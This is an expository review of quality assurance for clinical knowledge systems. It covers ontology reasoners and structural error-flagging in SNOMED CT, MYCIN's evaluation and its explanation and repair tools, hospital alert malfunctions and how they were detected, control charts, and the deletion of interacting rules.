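The builders of SNOMED CT and the National Cancer Institute's thesaurus use a description logic, one of a family of formal languages for defining concepts. A program called a reasoner, or classifier, can work out what follows from the definitions. *Using the Abstraction Network in Complement to Description Logics for Quality Assurance* (Wei and Bodenreider, 2010) describes the reasoner's two main tests, which check whether one concept is a kind of another and whether a concept could have any instances.

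Such a proof covers every possible world in which all the statements in the ontology are true. The reasoner proves that A is a kind of B if every A is a B in all of those worlds, and it reports a concept as impossible if nothing falls under it in any of them. A false statement excludes the real world from the set, but the reasoner has no information about which world is real, so it reports no contradiction as long as other worlds remain. For example, the statement that the foot is part of the pelvis is anatomically absurd but not contradictory, and the reasoner will draw further conclusions from it.

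The reasoner can catch a false statement only if another statement conflicts with it. If an ontology declares that nothing is both a procedure and a body structure, the reasoner will reject any concept that an editor has placed under both. When Wei and Bodenreider wrote, SNOMED CT's version of description logic was too limited to express such a declaration, so the reasoner would have accepted the concept. Before each release, SNOMED CT's editors corrected every contradiction that the reasoner could detect, so the only errors left for users to encounter were ones it could not detect.

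Wei and Bodenreider traced two of these. SNOMED CT listed "specimen obtained by amputation" beside "surgical excision sample", although an expert judged that it should come underneath, since amputation is a kind of excision. The link between the procedures themselves was also missing, so the two branches had the same error and did not contradict each other. The reasoner could not discover the missing link between the procedures, but once Wei and Bodenreider added it, the reasoner automatically moved the specimen to its proper place. A run over the whole terminology took about 17 minutes on a desktop computer.

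The other error was a duplicate. SNOMED CT listed "leukocyte specimen" as a kind of "white blood cell sample", although the two mean the same thing. The editors had marked the definition of "leukocyte specimen" as incomplete, so the reasoner could not infer that the concepts were equivalent. Once Wei and Bodenreider marked the definition as complete, it did.

### Flagging concepts that look suspicious

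Since a reasoner cannot find these errors, researchers have written programs that pick out concepts for experts to review. *Taxonomy-Based Approaches to Quality Assurance of Ontologies* (Halper, Perl and colleagues, 2017) surveys methods that use only the structure of an ontology. The program first groups concepts that have exactly the same types of relationship, ignoring is-a relations. For example, all specimens that have a link to a procedure and no other link go into one group. The program then divides each group into families, each consisting of a top concept and its descendants within the group.

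Concepts in very small families are suspicious because few others have been modelled in the same way. Concepts that belong to several families are also suspicious, because they are complicated and editors are more likely to make mistakes with them. In the National Cancer Institute's thesaurus, "transcription initiation" was the only concept in the hierarchy of biological processes with its combination of four relationship types. Reviewers decided the combination was wrong, and a later release removed it.

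Experts who reviewed both kinds of flagged concept usually found more errors among them than among the rest:

| Part of the ontology | Reason for the flag | Flagged concepts with errors | Other concepts with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNOMED CT, specimens | Several families | 55% | 29% |
| SNOMED CT, bleeding | Several families | 39% | 9% |
| Gene Ontology, biological processes | Several families | 30% | 22% |
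| SNOMED CT, procedures | Small family | 15% | 9% |
| National Cancer Institute, biological processes | Small family | 12% | 5% |

Among the bleeding concepts, the error rate rose with the number of families, from 27 percent for concepts in two families to 64 percent for those in four or more.

These flags help experts use their time well, but most of the errors are in concepts that are not flagged. About a fifth of the specimen concepts belonged to several families. If 55 percent of these and 29 percent of the others were wrong, every 1,000 concepts would include 110 wrong ones that were flagged and 232 that were not. An expert who read only the flagged concepts would see about a third of the errors. The method can also flag too many concepts to be useful. In the National Cancer Institute's hierarchy of tumours, for example, 81 percent of the concepts were in small families.

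Corrections also don't necessarily reduce the number of errors for long. When Halper's group repeated its review of the specimen hierarchy in 2009, it found as many erroneous concepts as in the 2004 version, but the errors were different. The editors had unwittingly introduced some while correcting the old ones, and others had come in with new concepts.

Other methods use the words in concept names to find relations that may be missing or wrong. For example, the name "childhood central nervous system mature teratoma" contains all the words of both "central nervous system mature teratoma" and "childhood central nervous system teratoma", so a program can predict that the concept is a kind of both. The same reasoning would make "family history of diabetes" a kind of diabetes, so a person still has to check the suggestions. A program that only matches words would not connect "leukocyte specimen"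 with "white blood cell sample" unless it had a list of synonyms.

A language model does not need such a list, since it has learned from medical text that leukocytes are white blood cells. Unlike a rule checker or a reasoner, it can also compare a statement with knowledge from outside the file. It could flag a statement that the foot is part of the pelvis, or a rule that prescribes half a dose for a patient with poor kidneys when even that is too much. These flags are closer to a reviewer's opinion than to a proof. The model may be wrong, and because it learned from much the same literature as the experts, it may miss some of the same errors they do.

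## Testing on cases and monitoring in daily use

Reviewers and checking programs examine the written file, whereas testers run the system on cases and judge its answers. A test covers only the cases someone chose, and it needs judges who can agree on the right answers.

### MYCIN against the physicians

In *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) gave MYCIN and nine human prescribers the same ten cases of meningitis, an inflammation of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. The task, described in the same team's *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, was to choose drugs before anyone had identified the organism responsible. Eight independent experts on meningitis then rated the prescriptions without knowing which came from the program. MYCIN had received an approval rating of about 75 percent in an earlier evaluation, and its builders had begun to wonder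 whether experts disagreed too much for anyone to score higher.

Experts found 65 percent of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, which is 52 of 80 judgements if all eight experts rated all ten cases. That figure is weak evidence of how good any particular rule is.

Specialists differ in how they treat infections, so when the experts rejected one of MYCIN's prescriptions, the cause could have been a faulty rule or a difference of opinion. XCON's testers had an easier job, because experts can usually agree on whether a computer's parts fit together. The MYCIN experts didn't need to look at the rules, so the study would have worked just as well for a program that nobody could read.

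Ten cases can test only a small part of a rule base that grew to about 500 rules. Suppose a faulty rule affects one patient in 50. Ten patients chosen at random would have an 82 percent chance of including nobody affected (0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82), and a tester would need 149 patients for a 95 percent chance of including at least one. Builders can do better by writing a test case for each rule. But they will tend to write cases for the situations they had in mind when they wrote the rule, so the tests can pass even if the rule fails in a situation they overlooked.

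### Four alerts at a Boston hospital

MYCIN never went into daily use on the wards, so there is no record of how its rules would have performed there. Hospital alert rules did go into daily use, and they left such a record. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (2016), Wright, Hickman and colleagues investigated four faults in the outpatient record system at Brigham and Women's Hospital. They had the source code, the logs and access to the people who had built the alerts.

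One of the alerts concerned amiodarone, a heart drug that often damages the thyroid. In English, the rule was:

> IF the patient has taken amiodarone for at least a year,
> and has had no thyroid test in the past year,
> THEN suggest a thyroid test.

In the computer, the rule identified amiodarone by a code number, 40. In November 2009 the drug's code changed to 7099, and nobody updated the rule. The effects appeared very slowly:

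1. Patients who were already taking amiodarone kept the old code in their records, so the alert continued to appear for them.
2. New patients received the new code, which the rule did not recognise. But the alert would not have appeared in their first year anyway, so for a year nothing visible changed.
3. After that, the number of alerts gradually fell as patients with the old code stopped taking the drug and patients with the new code took their place.

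In February 2013 Wright was demonstrating the system and happened to choose this alert as an example. It failed to appear for several test patients who should have triggered it. Staff corrected the rule the next day, after the fault had lasted more than three years.

To estimate how many alerts were missing, the team fitted a linear model to the periods when the alert was working, allowing for growth over time and for quieter weekends. The model predicted 33,293 alerts during the faulty period, but the system produced only 23,519, a shortfall of 9,774. The number of patients affected was smaller, because the same alert can appear many times for one patient.

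Reading the rule would probably not have exposed this fault. A physician would have approved the English version, because it was medically correct. Someone reading the coded version would have noticed the fault only if they knew that 40 was no longer the code for new prescriptions.

The discovery prompted the team to graph each of the system's 201 active alerts and look for odd shapes. An alert that suggested lead tests for two-year-olds stood out immediately. It had slowed abruptly in 2009, stopped, and started again in 2011, while similar alerts for children of other ages had carried on as normal. The team had to restore old backup tapes to see what the rule had contained. Someone had added two conditions, on the patient's sex and smoking status, without specifying which values should count, so the computer treated both as false for every child. The model's estimate of the loss was 176,708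 alerts over 850 days, or about 208 a day.

In this case the error was easy to see in the rule itself, which made a reminder about two-year-olds depend on whether they smoked. A checking program could also have caught it if its builders had known that the computer treated an empty list of values as false. But nobody was looking at the rule. Wright and colleagues suspect that an engineer had meant to edit a different one, and the hospital did not retest the other alerts after editing one.

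The other two faults produced too many alerts, and users reported them almost at once:

- A software upgrade changed the code that processed the rules. All the alerts together fired 1,240,017 times while the fault lasted, against an expected 380,835. The record of a healthy two-month-old boy filled up with reminders to order mammograms, Pap smears and cholesterol tests. Staff fixed this within a few days.
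- An outside service that classified drugs began to report, after someone restarted its server, that no drug belonged to the group that includes aspirin. An alert then recommended these drugs to heart patients who were already taking them, and fired 69,592 more times than expected in 19 days. Although users complained early, it took the hospital several weeks to find and fix the cause.

In three of the four cases, nobody had changed the rule that malfunctioned. Hospital rules share more than the common store of facts that Davis and King had in mind. They also depend on the same drug codes, outside services and the software that runs them, and a change to any of these can break a rule without altering its text.

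### How people found 68 faults

Wright, Ai and colleagues, in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, collected a larger set of faults, 68 from 14 US sites. They interviewed staff at five organisations, invited reports through professional mailing lists, and searched logs and user comments.

| How the fault came to light | Faults |
|---|---|
| A user reported it | 37 |
| Someone reviewed the logs of how often alerts fired | 17 |
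| Someone read the comments users left when dismissing alerts | 5 |
| Testing | 5 |
| Someone reviewed how often clinicians used the drugs or tests named in the rules | 2 |
| A demonstration of the system | 1 |
| An investigation of a different fault | 1 |

Reading through the rules does not appear in this list, and testing accounts for only five faults. These counts don't show that either method is ineffective, because the table shows how people found the faults that had got past earlier checks, not how many faults those checks stopped. The people interviewed described many faults that testers had caught before release, but the team left these out unless they came from a defect in the record software. An analyst who corrects a wrong age limit while reading a draft also adds nothing to the count.

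The figure for log reviews also needs caution, because the researchers found some of those 17 faults by examining the logs of five record systems for this study. Hospitals left to themselves would probably have found fewer this way.

The causes give a better idea of what a reader might have seen. In 14 cases the design was right but someone built the rule incorrectly, for example by entering 10 instead of 16 as the minimum age for a screening reminder. In another 11, the design was wrong. For example, one expert wanted an alert for all patients receiving heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, but left one of its two main forms off the list. A careful reader with the right knowledge could have caught many of these 25 errors, though the missing form of heparin would have been harder to notice.

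More than half of the faults arose at least partly outside the rule:

- In ten cases, a new code or term came into use and nobody updated the rule.
- Ten came from defects in the record software, which almost always appeared during upgrades.
- Seven arose when staff moved rules from one computer system to another, such as from the test system to the live one.
- Six involved unexpected values. For example, a rule might expect a number for a patient's potassium level and instead find a note that the blood sample was damaged.
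- Four came from outside services.

A code change can have opposite effects in different rules. If the pharmacy changes the code of a drug that triggers an alert, the alert stops. But if the laboratory changes the code of the test that an alert recommends, the rule does not recognise the result, and the alert continues to appear after the patient has had the test.

### Why silent failures last

A silent failure is a fault that keeps a system from producing output when it should. Of the 68 faults in the collection, 18 prevented alerts that should have appeared, and 33 caused alerts that should not have. The true share of silent failures is probably higher, because users are much more likely to report a wrong alert than a missing one.

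A physician can spot a wrong alert, such as a mammogram reminder for a baby boy, because it appears on the screen. But when a reminder for an overdue thyroid test fails to appear, the screen looks the same as it does for a patient who needs no test. To notice the fault, the physician would have to remember that the test was due, and the hospital installed the alert because physicians sometimes forget. A missing alert therefore tends to go unnoticed when the physician has forgotten the test, which is when the alert is most needed.

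Users may not report even a complete failure. One hospital in the collection used an outside service to judge whether the scans its physicians ordered were appropriate. When the connection failed for four days, alerts fell from over 1,000 a day to none. Nobody complained, and the hospital found out only because it had a program that monitored the number of alerts.

User reports can also fail to reach the people who could act on them. In the Boston investigation, users often knew about the faults, while the hospital's safety leaders and software developers were mostly unaware of them. The team also surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, the physicians in charge of such systems at American hospitals. Twenty-seven had experienced at least one malfunction and 24 had learned of malfunctions from users, but only six had found any by reviewing reports on how the alerts performed. Eighteen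 had little or no confidence that their procedures would prevent or detect every fault before it reached users. The survey went to a professional mailing list and the respondents chose to answer, so these proportions may not hold for all hospitals.

### Control charts

Factories have long used control charts to detect when a machine has gone out of adjustment. An inspector plots a measurement over time and works out the range in which it would vary by chance. A point outside that range suggests that something has changed.

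*Statistical Process Control Methods for Expert System Performance Monitoring* (1996) applied these methods to GermWatcher, an expert system at Washington University School of Medicine. It used p-charts, which plot a proportion, in this case the system's error rate. The data on errors came from infection control nurses, who reviewed GermWatcher's output every day and changed the results they disagreed with. *Monitoring Expert System Performance Using Continuous User Feedback* (Kahn, Steib and colleagues, 1996) tested whether the nurses' disagreement rate was a good measure of performance. The rate fell after each round of corrections to the rules, and a full evaluation about six months after the first confirmed that the system had improved markedly.

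Most hospitals have no one to review every case, so they have to make do with counts of how often each alert fires. For these they can use a c-chart. If an alert fires c times in an average month and the firings are independent of one another, the standard deviation is about √c, and the chart's limits lie at

c ± 3√c.

For an alert that averages 100 firings a month, the standard deviation is 10 and the limits are 70 and 130. If the alert breaks completely, the next month's count of zero is far outside them. A gradual failure like the amiodarone one is harder to see. Suppose the alert loses two firings a month, so that the counts run 98, 96, 94 and so on. Four common tests would respond at different times:

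| Test | Month in which it gives a warning |
|---|---|
| One count lies outside the limits of 70 and 130 | 16 |
| Two of three successive counts lie more than two standard deviations from the average, on the same side | 12 |
| Eight successive counts lie on the same side of the average | 8 |
| Six successive counts steadily rise or fall | 6 |

Chance alone would move real counts up or down by about ten a month. This would hide a decline of two and interrupt the long runs, so the last two tests would usually take longer than the table shows.

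The more sensitive tests also give more false alarms. If counts are equally likely to fall above or below the average, the chance that eight in a row fall on the same side is 2 × (1/2)⁸, or one in 128. A hospital that charts 154 alerts that are all working properly should expect about one of them to show such a run at any given time.

In *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017) tried these four tests on the alerts at Oregon Health and Science University. One of the researchers looked at five years of graphs for 226 rules and picked out 21 that seemed odd. The team then read the rules' records, checked work logs and talked to analysts, pharmacists and clinicians. They confirmed four faults, found legitimate explanations for eight, and could not classify the other nine. Neither analysts nor users had noticed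 any of the four faults.

- Analysts had created a dummy entry for the blood thinner enoxaparin, so that physicians who chose it would see an alert directing them to the correct order form. During routine maintenance, the real entry went onto the list that physicians searched. They began to choose that one, and the alert dropped from its usual 60 to 100 firings a month to fewer than ten.
- An alert for patients who were leaving hospital without an ordered flu vaccination needed someone to switch it on each year. In two seasons the responsible analyst was on leave and nobody did.
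- An alert about missing height measurements, which physicians need for calculating chemotherapy doses, stopped when the clinic it was tied to ceased to exist as a department in the record system.
- Analysts had edited a rule about heart disease so that a wider range of drugs would suppress the alert. It should then have fired less often, but from the day of the edit it fired at least twice as often. The rate later fell to just below its old level.

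The pharmacy specialists who had worked on the heart disease rule could read it, and they knew what the edit had changed and on exactly which day, but they could not explain why the alert's rate had risen. Nobody knew why it had fallen again.

The control charts worked less well than the 95 percent sensitivity reported by Kassakian and colleagues suggests. Only 154 of the 226 rules had a stable enough history for the method. Among these, the charts flagged 18 of the 19 rules that the researcher had picked out by eye. The sensitivity figure therefore measures agreement with one person's judgement of the graphs, and most of the 19 rules were not confirmed faults. The charts also flagged 44 rules that had looked normal to the researcher, so an analyst relying on them would have had to investigate 62 rules, or 40 percent of the 154.

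An analyst monitoring the charts from month to month would probably find events easier to explain, because people still remember what they changed last week. Much of the difficulty in Oregon was that the events were up to five years old. Hospitals can also use more elaborate statistics. *Unsupervised anomaly detection of implausible electronic health records* summarises a comparison of six statistical methods, all of which found the known malfunctions, but this doesn't show how many unknown ones a method would miss.

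### Faults that leave the counts steady

A control chart can show only changes in an alert's behaviour. Of the 68 faults in the 14-site collection, 37 were present from the day the hospital switched the rule on. When a rule is faulty from the start, its average already includes the effect of the fault, so the chart looks normal. For example, a pneumonia vaccination alert intended for adults appeared only for children from the start.

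Many systems let clinicians type a reason when they dismiss an alert, and these comments can expose some of the faults that charts miss. In *Cranky comments*, Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues read samples of the comments on each of 120 rules that had received at least ten, and checked them against the rules and the patients' records. They judged 62 of the rules broken and another 13 in need of improvement. These 75 rules made up 27 percent of all the rules active at the organisation, even though the team had not examined rules with fewer comments. The team called a rule broken if even one alert contradicted its stated logic.

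One of the broken rules warned about low potassium in patients taking the heart drug digoxin. Users objected that the patient's potassium was normal or that someone had just measured it. The rule fired on any result that wasn't a number, such as a note about a damaged sample. After analysts corrected it, the alert fired 474 times a week instead of 977, so about half of the earlier alerts had probably been wrong.

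The number of comments was a poor guide to which rules needed fixing. When the team ranked the rules by how often users commented, only eight of the top 20 had a fault or needed improvement, fewer than the 12 or 13 expected by chance. Ranking them using a list of words and punctuation that suggest annoyance worked much better, as 16 of the top 20 had a fault or needed improvement. The analysts could also see where to look from typical complaints such as "He is on beta blocker!" The organisation now sends its analysts all the comments from the previous day, with the irritable ones highlighted.

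Hospitals with thousands of alerts need a way to decide which to examine first. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, screened about 1,500 alerts that interrupt clinicians at the Mayo Clinic. They counted how often staff dismissed each alert without acting on it and found that 11 alerts accounted for nearly half of all dismissals. More than 30 clinicians, managers and technical specialists then reviewed the most frequently dismissed alerts in an existing committee meeting, which took much less effort than investigating every alert separately.

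One of the 11 alerts warned that a patient was not under the right isolation precautions for an infection. Dismissals rose sharply in April 2023, around the time the clinic ended universal masking for COVID-19. Technical staff inspected the alert and found no logical error and no recent change. The problem was that it interrupted bedside nurses, who considered the task outside their job. Infection control staff had originally wanted the alert for their own surveillance, and the team recommended showing it only to them. The alert worked as written, so staff could not have found the problem by reading the rule unless they also knew who received the alert.

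A high dismissal rate is weak evidence of a fault, because staff also dismissed about three quarters of the alerts outside the top 11. Neither comments nor dismissals can reveal a silent failure, because staff can't respond to an alert that never appears. If a rule has failed silently from the start, its firing count will also look steady, so staff may have no sign that anything is wrong.

*Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes several faults that are very hard to detect from an alert's output. One alert suggested treatment for smokers who were not already taking a drug to help them quit. The rule's list of these drugs included varenicline tablets. In 2021 American regulators approved a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes, and the system automatically added it to the list because the list specified only the ingredient.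 Smokers who used the spray then no longer triggered the alert, but there were probably too few of them to noticeably change how often it fired. One of the researchers found the fault after he saw an advertisement for the spray on Facebook and wondered whether it had got onto any of his hospital's lists.

Similar errors had occurred at several organisations. Some alerts that recommended beta blockers for heart patients did not appear for those who used beta blocker eye drops for glaucoma. A tool for recruiting older people on several blood pressure drugs also selected people who used minoxidil, originally a blood pressure drug, on their scalps for hair loss. Someone found the minoxidil error by auditing the tool's logic, so reading the rules sometimes exposes a fault in a live system.

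Once the researchers had recognised the pattern, they could search for it with a simple query that picks out every list containing both a form of a drug that acts on the whole body and a form that acts only locally, such as eye drops. Wright and colleagues report that such lists are often wrong and that the query finds many errors for the effort it takes. Analysts can run it on every rule at once, including rules whose alerts have never fired, because the lists are written out explicitly.

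## Tracing a wrong answer to its cause

Once someone notices a wrong answer, the next step is to find its cause. At the Boston hospital, staff corrected the amiodarone alert within a day of noticing the fault, but they took weeks to trace the false alarms about aspirin to an outside service. Transparency ought to help more with tracing than with any other part of upkeep, because the system can record every rule it uses. MYCIN's builders developed this kind of tracing further than most.

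### Asking why and how

*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, prints a session in which MYCIN prompts a physician to say whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. The physician can type WHY instead of answering. MYCIN then displays the current rule, RULE037, and separates the conditions already established from the one still open. The established conditions are that the organism is Gram-negative, rod-shaped, and able to grow with or without oxygen. If the patient did not catch it in hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8) that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria that includes *E. coli*.

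A second WHY moves up a level and shows that MYCIN needs the family because another rule, RULE003, uses it to identify the organism. The command HOW moves down to the source of a fact. When the physician asks how MYCIN established that the organism can grow with or without oxygen, the program cites RULE027. For the Gram stain, it cites the physician's answer to question 11. This last kind of reply helps with tracing because it separates a faulty rule from a mistake in the data.

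These commands rely on a record called the history tree. Each node is a goal, such as finding the organism's identity, and lists the questions and rules that MYCIN used to pursue it. If a rule failed, the tree also records which condition failed, so the program can explain why it did not reach a conclusion. In another example, a user asks why MYCIN ruled out streptococcus. Only RULE033 could have identified the organism as streptococcus, and it required a round organism, whereas this one was definitely a rod.

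MYCIN could search its own rules in this way because their authors had built them from a library of only about 60 basic functions. But the explanation program used a separate routine for each type of question, which programmers had written from their own understanding of the engine. These routines did not read the engine's code, so anyone who changed the engine would have had to check that the routines still described it correctly.

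### From a wrong diagnosis to a missing rule

With WHY and HOW, the physician has to decide what to ask next. TEIRESIAS, a program for helping experts correct MYCIN, could direct the search itself. Davis (1979), in *Interactive Transfer of Expertise*, gives a complete session. MYCIN had concluded that *E. coli* or *Pseudomonas* was probably causing a patient's blood infection. The expert objected that *Pseudomonas* should not be on the list, and that *Klebsiella* and a type of *Proteus* should be. The search went as follows:

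1. TEIRESIAS began with *Pseudomonas* and displayed the rule responsible, RULE184. This rule gives weak evidence (0.3) for *Pseudomonas* if the organism is a Gram-negative rod that can grow with or without oxygen, and if its family is unknown.
2. The expert approved the rule but said that it should have failed in this case. MYCIN should have worked out that the family was Enterobacteriaceae.
3. TEIRESIAS found two rules that could have established this, and marked the condition that had stopped each one. One applied only if the Gram stain was unknown. The other applied only to infections that patients had caught in hospital.
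4. The expert said that both rules were correct and that both had been right to fail.
5. The remaining explanation was a missing rule. The expert typed one in, which gave strong evidence (0.8) for Enterobacteriaceae if the patient had a primary infection of the blood and the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body.
6. TEIRESIAS ran the case again. *Pseudomonas* had gone, and *Klebsiella* and *Proteus* had appeared, because another rule could now use the family to suggest them.

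The expert read three rules and answered eight short questions to get from the wrong conclusion to the missing rule. The new rule was number 383, so reading every rule would have taken far longer. When a rule gives a wrong conclusion, either the rule is wrong or it relied on something false. If it relied on something false, the program moves back to the rules that produced that false conclusion. Davis points out that experts find it much easier to say what they know that would have prevented a particular mistake than to say everything a program should know about a patient.

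But Davis had created this fault by deleting a rule, and TEIRESIAS addresses the expert in the session as "Dr. Davis". The session therefore shows that the method can work, but not how often physicians could use it to find real faults. Davis also acknowledges that adding one rule at a time suits the later stages of building a system, when only a few rules are missing. Early on, whole areas of knowledge may be missing.

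One step in the session shows how a repair can fit a single case too closely. TEIRESIAS had compared the new rule with existing ones and found that similar rules usually mentioned where the organism had entered the body. It suggested adding a condition that the organism had entered through the gut, as it had in this patient, and the expert agreed. The rule was then certain to work for this patient, but it would not fire for a similar patient if the organism had entered elsewhere. Davis concedes that the correct condition might have been broader, in which case the repair introduced an error that would give no sign when it occurred.

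### Reasons that nobody wrote down

At several points TEIRESIAS asked the expert whether a rule was correct. The expert had to answer from their own medical knowledge, because the rules did not include the reasons behind them. Clancey discovered how much the rules left out while building GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students, as he describes in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1982).

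One of the rules is not to give the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug settles in growing bones and can permanently blacken the teeth, but the rule doesn't include this reason. A physician who knows it can decide to break the rule when the infection might kill the child. Someone who has only the rule can't tell whether such a case is an exception, or whether eight is the right age.

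Other rules contained instructions to the engine that looked like medical conditions. RULE535 amounts to this:

> IF the infection is meningitis,
> and there is only circumstantial evidence about its cause,
> and the meningitis is bacterial,
> and the patient is over 17,
> and the patient is an alcoholic,
> THEN there is evidence for pneumococcus (0.3) or *E. coli* (0.2).

MYCIN tested the conditions from top to bottom, and its developers used their order to control the consultation, although it makes no logical difference. The condition about age comes before the one about alcoholism so that the program does not ask whether a small child is an alcoholic. The first three conditions make MYCIN establish that the patient has meningitis, and that it is bacterial, before it considers particular bacteria. About 40 rules began in a similar way. Nothing in the rules distinguished these controls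 from the medical evidence, so an editor could have moved the alcoholism condition to the top without realising that this would change the consultation.

WHY could not reveal these purposes either, because MYCIN answered it only with the rule that needed the fact. Sometimes there was no deeper reason. For example, MYCIN asked about alcoholism before steroids because it tried rules in numerical order, and the steroid rule, number 543, came later.

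RULE500 shows how this affects someone tracing an error. It divides the protein level in the spinal fluid into five ranges and gives certainty factors for and against different kinds of meningitis in each, 18 in all. An expert summarised the rule by saying that a value below 40 suggested a virus, while one above 100 suggested bacteria, a fungus or tuberculosis. A trace might lead a physician to one of the 18 factors, but nothing in the rule would help them decide whether it was wrong.

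The rules' authors could not always supply the missing reasons. When Clancey asked physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed, they very often could not, or answered slowly and tentatively. Unravelling the rules to build NEOMYCIN, a new version of MYCIN with an explicit problem-solving strategy, took many hours of consultation with the original authors. Clancey later wrote that the group already knew from experience that building a knowledge base was more than generating rules and "dropping them into a pot".

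TEIRESIAS asked experts to explain each new or changed rule, because MYCIN's experts had occasionally been astonished by an old rule that seemed to make little sense. The explanation recorded for RULE383 is that MYCIN had failed to determine the organism's family, which let RULE184 draw the wrong conclusion. From this, a later maintainer can learn which fault the rule was meant to repair, but not why the rule is medically sound.

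Neches, Swartout and Moore proposed a more thorough record in *Enhanced Maintenance and Explanation of Expert Systems through Explicit Models of Their Development* (1985). Builders would write facts about the subject and general methods for solving problems, and a program would derive the working system from them and record each step. A maintainer could then trace a piece of the system back to the facts and methods it was derived from.

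Builders have to write derivation records in addition to the rules, and these records can also contain errors. The recorded reason for a rule may be wrong even when the rule is right. Low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis, and medical students long remembered this by thinking that the bacteria eat the glucose. Clancey notes that research has discredited this explanation, although it remains a useful memory aid. A maintainer who relied too heavily on the recorded reason might delete a good rule.

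### When every rule is right

In *Sociopathic Knowledge Bases* (1989), Wilkins and Ma give three main causes of error in rule bases that deal with uncertain evidence: missing rules, wrong rules, and harmful interactions between good rules. TEIRESIAS could help an expert find a missing or wrong rule. Harmful interactions are harder to trace because the expert can examine every rule involved and find nothing to correct.

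Suppose one rule gives evidence of 0.6 for *E. coli* if the patient has a low count of white blood cells. Another gives 0.5 if the patient's defences against infection are weak. Both are reasonable. But in this patient, the only reason for thinking that the defences are weak is the same low count. By MYCIN's formula for combining certainty factors, the total is

0.6 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8.

The program has counted one laboratory result twice. If separate evidence supports *Klebsiella* at 0.7, this double counting moves *E. coli* from below *Klebsiella* in the ranking to above it.

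A trace would show everything that happened, but asking the usual questions would not reveal the fault, because the expert would say that both rules were correct and should have fired. When an expert rejected the answer but found no error in the reasoning, TEIRESIAS had a last-resort option that treated this as a possible sign of a fault in the engine. A check for duplicate rules might not help either, because the two rules test different facts. Deleting the second rule would correct this patient's diagnosis but would also remove useful evidence for patients whose defences are weak for other reasons, such as steroid treatment.

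When a rule only suggests a conclusion, a wrong answer does not necessarily mean that the rule needs correcting. Wilkins and Ma describe a rule that suggests *Klebsiella* when a patient has had surgery and has a Gram-negative infection. It applied to 18 of 104 cases, of which 10 were *Klebsiella* and eight were not. They gave the rule a strength of 0.77, using a somewhat different formula from the one MYCIN's builders described.

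An obvious repair is to narrow the rule from surgery to neurosurgery. It then gives wrong evidence in two cases instead of eight, but its strength rises to 0.92, which makes the two remaining mistakes harder for other rules to outweigh. It also covers only about six of the 23 *Klebsiella* cases, instead of 10.

### Choosing which rules to delete

Wilkins and Ma call a rule base "sociopathic" if every rule is good by itself but the system would perform better without some of them. They first tried to correct such rule bases as TEIRESIAS did, one wrong diagnosis at a time. Correcting one case often made the system get others wrong, and the process seldom led to an acceptable set of rules. They admit it might have worked if they had adjusted the rules' strengths, but they had calculated these from the cases and did not want to change them arbitrarily.

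They illustrate the problem with six rules and ten cases, two of which the system gets wrong. Someone who starts with the first wrong case finds two rules to blame, R4 and R5. Deleting R4 would make the system get another case wrong, so deleting R5 seems sensible. But after that, deleting any other rule still leaves at least one case wrong. Deleting R1 and R4 instead corrects every case. Deleting R4 does harm only while R1 is still there, which testing one deletion at a time would not reveal.

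A large rule base has too many combinations of rules to test them all. Each additional rule doubles the number of subsets, so 370 rules have 2³⁷⁰, or about 2 × 10¹¹¹. There could still be a shortcut that avoids testing every subset, so Wilkins and Ma proved that the general problem is NP-hard. This means that a fast method for solving it would also yield fast methods for a large class of problems for which nobody has found one.

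Their proof starts with satisfiability, a problem known to be hard. The task is to make each variable in a list true or false so that every statement in another list holds. One statement might be "A is true or B is false". The proof turns each variable into a rule, where keeping the rule means "true" and deleting it means "false". It turns each statement into a case that the system gets right if the statement holds. In the example, the system gets the case right if rule A is kept or rule B is deleted. Anyone who could quickly find the best set of rules could therefore also solve satisfiability quickly.

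The proof allows the method of combining evidence to differ from case to case, so it does not directly apply to a system that uses MYCIN's formula throughout. It also concerns the worst case, so a particular rule base may be easier.

In practice, maintainers can settle for a good set of rules instead of the best one. Wilkins and Ma wrote a program that scores each rule by how much it contributes to wrong diagnoses, deletes the worst few, and runs all the cases again. They tried it on about 370 rules and 112 solved cases from Stanford. The program removed 21 rules, and the number of correct diagnoses rose from 73 to 80.

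The gain was uneven. Correct diagnoses of brain tumours rose from 3 to 10 out of 16, but those of bacterial meningitis fell from 14 to 12 out of 16. The program had chosen its deletions using the same 112 cases, so the improvement might be smaller for new patients. Wilkins and Ma planned to test this by setting some cases aside for testing.

### Justifications in ontologies

An ontology's reasoner can draw a wrong conclusion from statements that are far apart in the file. To help an editor find them, a program can compute a justification, a smallest set of statements that entails the conclusion. "Smallest" here means that the conclusion no longer follows from the set if any one statement is removed. For example, an ontology might conclude that a broken toe is a disorder of the pelvis from these four statements:

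- A broken toe is a disorder of the toe.
- The toe is part of the foot.
- The foot is part of the pelvis.
- A disorder of a part is also a disorder of the whole.

The person editing the ontology can ignore everything else in it and quickly see that the third statement is false. In *Debugging Unsatisfiable Classes in OWL Ontologies* (2005), Kalyanpur and colleagues added several debugging aids to an ontology editor, including one that picked out the statements responsible for an error. In their user study, the aids significantly improved debugging.

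A conclusion can have more than one justification, and correcting only one leaves the conclusion in place. If the ontology also lists the foot as part of the leg and the leg as part of the pelvis, deleting the third statement will not remove the conclusion. The number of justifications can grow very quickly. If a chain has ten links and the ontology supports each link in two separate ways, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, justifications. To break the chain, the editor has to remove both supports for at least one link, but does not have to read every justification.

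Even a short justification can be hard to understand. Suppose an ontology defines a high-risk patient as one whose allergies are all severe, and states that every high-risk patient needs an adrenaline pen. It follows that a patient with no allergies needs a pen, because "all allergies are severe" is true when there are no allergies. Both statements sound sensible, and an editor could read them without seeing how they lead to this conclusion. The definition should also have required the patient to have at least one allergy.

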